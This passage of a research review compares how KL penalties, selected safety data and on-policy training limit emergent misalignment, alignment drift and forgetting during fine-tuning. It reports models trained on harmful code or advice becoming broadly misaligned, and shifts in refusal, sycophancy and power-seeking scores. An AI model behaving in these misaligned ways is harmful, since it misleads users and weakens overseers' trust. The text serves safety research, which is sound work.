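When the model was fine-tuned on code, a penalty weight of λ = 0.03 removed 87% of the general misalignment and barely affected what the model learned. The same weight removed only 27% when the model was fine-tuned on legal advice, so a developer who tuned λ on code would leave most of the misalignment that the legal data causes. At λ = 0.3, the model learned very little from either dataset.

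### When the reference model is confidently wrong

Kaczér and colleagues also built an arithmetic dataset in which the symbols change meaning. In one version, + and × swap, so 4 + 2 equals 8. After plain fine-tuning, the model scored 30.0%, 34.3% and 37.7% on three altered versions. With the penalty at λ = 0.1, it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. When the symbols kept their usual meaning, the penalised model scored 48.2% and the unpenalised one 37.0%.

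The complete failure is surprising at this weight. Suppose the reference model gives almost all its probability to the old answer, and let p be the fine-tuned model's probability for the new one. With a forward-KL penalty, training minimises

−log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

which gives p = 1/1.1, or 91%. With a reverse-KL penalty, the best p is about 85% if the reference model gave the new answer a probability of e⁻¹⁰. The penalty should therefore make the model less certain of the new answer without preventing it from learning. The effective weight may have been well above 0.1, for instance if the code summed the KL over tokens but averaged the task loss. Another possibility is that one epoch was too short.

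The penalty did not lower the score on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before training, 41.60% after plain fine-tuning and 44.55% with the penalty. The gain is probably more than noise, since five further runs of plain fine-tuning averaged 40.68% with a standard deviation of 0.71, but none of those runs used the KL penalty. The penalty may conflict less with this task because the answers are phrases from the passage, which are already fairly likely under the reference model.

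In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a three-billion-parameter model learned less as the penalty weight β increased. It solved 66.3% of problems before training and 90.7% after training without a penalty. With a penalty, it solved 87.7% at β = 0.1, 78.3% at β = 0.3, and 61.3% at β = 1, which is worse than before training. These are averages over three runs.

### Selected safety data as an alternative

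Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing ordinary, well-behaved answers into the training data. They chose answers to which an aligned model assigns much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models do. They removed refusals because these made the model less coherent on general questions. The next table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions for this method, with 5% extra data, and for the KL penalty at λ = 0.1.

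| Training data | 7B: KL penalty | 7B: selected data | 32B: KL penalty | 32B: selected data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Legal | 2.21 | 0.79 | 5.83 | 4.01 |
| Medical | 1.58 | 1.48 | 2.50 | 7.89 |
| Security | 2.04 | 1.26 | 2.92 | 5.68 |

The selected data did better than the penalty on all four datasets with the smaller model, but the penalty did better on three of the four with the larger model. Kaczér and colleagues report that adding more data narrows that gap.

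The clearer advantage of the selected data is that it barely interfered with learning. The smaller model learned the narrow behaviours fully and the altered arithmetic about as well as with plain fine-tuning. But between 11% and 15% of its answers to general questions were incoherent, more than under the KL penalty.

This seems to contradict *Selective Generalization*, where a KL penalty beat mixing, but the two studies computed the penalty on different text. Azarbal and colleagues used aligned examples, whereas Kaczér and colleagues used the harmful training data, where the penalty directly opposes the task.

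### Alignment drift after harmless training

Harmless training data can also change a model's behaviour. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking, in four models trained on mathematics or programming. The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points. Improvements and declines were about equally common, and the largest change was 26 points.

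The researchers added a reverse-KL penalty for two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. They compared 112 detailed scores with those of the original models. In the table, "unchanged" means the change was within five points of zero by a statistical test.

| β | Scores shifted | Scores unchanged | Unclear | Average absolute change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32 | 33 | 47 | 4.68 |
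| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 49 | 4.26 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 35 | 50 | 3.80 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 46 | 53 | 2.29 |

A weight of 0.05 made little difference to the average change, and a weight of 0.5 roughly halved it. Some of the remaining 2.29 points is probably noise, because a few of the tests have only 250 questions and random errors don't cancel in an average of absolute values. Each setting again had only one training run.

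The penalty pulled scores back towards the original model's, reversing some improvements as well as harmful changes. Individual scores did not always move steadily as β rose.

The researchers also saw a partial recovery in the model's internal activations. They measured the distance between the average activations for prompts the model should refuse and those for prompts it should answer. After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics, this distance was 87% of its original value at β = 0.05 and 92% at higher values of β.

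The main gap in this experiment is that the paper gives no mathematics or programming scores for the penalised models. A model that learned nothing would also show no drift, so we can't tell whether β = 0.5 preserved alignment while still letting the model learn the tasks, or mostly prevented learning.

### Instruction tuning from a base model

The experiments so far used reference models that could already follow instructions. In *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Shi (2025) used Llama-2-7B as the reference, a base model trained only to predict text. The results come from an earlier paper, *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024). Shi trained the model to follow instructions on about 1,000 or about 9,000 examples, with a reverse-KL penalty.

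The benchmark score below is the average across 18 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures instruction following as the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Training | λ | Benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | – | 49.32 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 examples | 0 | 48.79 | 2.58 |
| 1,000 examples | 0.01 | 48.81 | 2.58 |
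| 1,000 examples | 0.1 | 48.77 | 2.44 |
| 1,000 examples | 1 | 49.26 | 0.06 |
| 9,000 examples | 0 | 45.54 | 2.28 |
| 9,000 examples | 1 | 49.31 | 0.04 |

The two lower weights did not protect the benchmark scores, and λ = 1 restored them by almost undoing the training. A value between 0.1 and 1 might have worked better. The smaller dataset is also a poor test of protection, because plain fine-tuning on it lowered the scores by only half a point. Plain fine-tuning on the larger dataset lowered them by 3.8 points, but Shi reports results for only λ = 1 on that dataset.

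The choice of reference model explains much of this result. A base model doesn't follow instructions, so staying close to it conflicts with the purpose of the training.

### Does drift on the new task predict forgetting?

Testing every earlier behaviour is impractical, so a measurement that predicts forgetting would be useful. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose the forward KL from the original model, measured only on the new task's prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on six general benchmarks. A curve based on the KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

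In a small image network, the same measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Lambert quotes this higher figure when summarising the result, but it does not apply to language models. The network had learned to classify clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so it could label an image of a 4 as 8. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained it only on digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Reverse KL explained 93% of the variation and total variation 80%, while measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

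Because many labels were correct, the researchers could also choose labels that kept drift low. Suppose the original network gives an image of an even digit the label 4 with probability 0.3, the label 8 with probability 0.1, and odd labels otherwise. The closest accurate model keeps the same proportions, giving 4 with probability 0.75 and 8 with probability 0.25, and has a reverse KL of 0.92 nats from the original. The reverse KL is 1.20 nats for a model that always answers 4 and 2.30 for one that always answers 8.

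Supervised training on the closest labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the labels and kept the training method the same. It remains unclear how well the result carries over to language models, where nobody can compute the closest distribution.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relationship in language models. They trained two small models in three ways on each of three tasks: instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle. Across all 18 runs, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line explains only about 27% of the variation.

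Much of that weakness seems to come from combining tasks with very different KL values. When calculated separately for each task from the published figures, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two. Six runs per task is a small sample, but these correlations fit *RL's Razor* much better. Three of the runs show that a KL value means little without knowing the task.

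| Model and training | New task | KL from original | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised on its own initial answers | General knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised on a larger model's answers | Instruction following | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, reinforcement learning | Arithmetic puzzle | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The run with the lowest KL forgot the most. A developer can use KL to compare runs on the same task, but a KL limit that works for the arithmetic puzzle could be far too loose for general knowledge, so KL limits may not transfer between tasks much better than penalty weights do.

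### On-policy data matters more than the penalty

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B gained 11.1 points on general knowledge from supervised fine-tuning but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points on general knowledge and lost nothing on the other tasks.

The KL penalty could explain this difference, since GRPO normally includes one. Chen and colleagues compared training with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). Learning and forgetting were similar either way, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. GRPO with the penalty also caused the most forgetting in that case, so it may be the only one in which there was much forgetting to prevent. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their language-model runs, and reinforcement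 learning still caused little forgetting.

Both groups credit on-policy data, which are answers the model has just written, for the reduced forgetting. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two features separately. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while training on right and wrong answers from other sources caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

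On-policy training probably helps because it reweights answers the model already gives. Sampling answers from the model and keeping only the correct ones produces the always-correct distribution closest, in reverse KL, to the model's current one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to the closest accurate policy overall, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

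Chen and colleagues found that supervised training on correct answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting. When they instead generated new answers at the start of each epoch, the model forgot little or nothing and matched the accuracy of ordinary supervised training.

On-policy training can still cause forgetting. When Chen and colleagues moved the new task further from anything the model already did, in a simulation with simple distributions, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as well. On-policy data also offers no obvious protection when the reward favours the unwanted behaviour, as in the refusal example with the faulty reward. The language-model tasks in both papers had answers that a program could check.

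The evidence on safety behaviour is also limited. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, but their main results average these with tests of knowledge and mathematics, which could hide a fall in refusals. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* reports safety results separately, and GRPO changed alignment scores by an average of 1.53 points, less than a third of the change under supervised fine-tuning. The GRPO runs had a penalty of β = 0.005, but they also used a lower learning rate and fewer steps, and there was no GRPO run without the penalty, so its contribution can't be determined from these results.

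### Penalties and early stopping

If a penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, a developer could stop early and avoid running the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gave some support to this equivalence in 2022, but for reward exploitation rather than for preserving behaviour.

In the toy model, early stopping and the reference-model penalty are equivalent. With a learning rate of 0.01, stopping unpenalised training after 69 steps leaves the model halfway between its starting point and the task optimum. Training with a penalty of β = 1 converges to the same point.

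Early stopping and the penalty are no longer equivalent when a task involves several changes that the model learns at different speeds. Suppose the task loss for one change is ten times as steep as for another, and the penalty on task prompts is steeper by the same factor. A penalty with β = 1 then halves both changes. Stopping after 69 steps also halves the fast change, but allows only 7% of the slow one. Early stopping is therefore better than the penalty at preventing slow unwanted changes, and worse at preventing fast ones.

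Some unwanted changes happen quickly. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Qwen2.5-3B's instruction-following score fell by 11.8 points during training on mathematics, with 7.4 of those points lost by the first checkpoint. The researchers conclude that early stopping is unlikely to prevent such drift completely. In the liminal training experiments, early stopping also failed to block the unwanted trait, but an early penalty worked.

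The code results from Kaczér and colleagues also suggest that a penalty can do more than reproduce the effect of shorter training. With λ = 0.03, the model learned the narrow task almost completely and showed little general misalignment. Early stopping could match this only if, without the penalty, general misalignment appeared after the model had learned the narrow task. A direct test would compare a penalised model with an unpenalised checkpoint with the same score on that task.

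### The same weight in different studies

Three of the supervised studies tested a weight of 0.1, with very different results.

| Study | New task | Effect on earlier behaviour | Effect on learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaczér and colleagues | Harmful code or advice | About 90% less general misalignment | 31% to 62% fewer misaligned answers in the same domain |
| *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* | Mathematics or programming | 19% less change in alignment scores | Not reported |
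| Shi | Following instructions | No benefit | AlpacaEval score of 2.44 instead of 2.58 |

In the earlier sweep on news questions, a weight of 0.1 also had little effect on learning. The studies differ in their data, learning rates and number of epochs, and possibly in how their code averages the KL, so the effective weight may have varied between them as much as the results did.

A KL penalty reduced emergent misalignment more clearly than any other behaviour, and Kaczér and colleagues measured both the reduction and the accompanying loss in task performance. The evidence for refusals and truthfulness is weaker because it comes mainly from averages over many alignment scores, without matching task results. None of these experiments tested whether a reasoning model's written reasoning stays readable, which matters to developers who monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.
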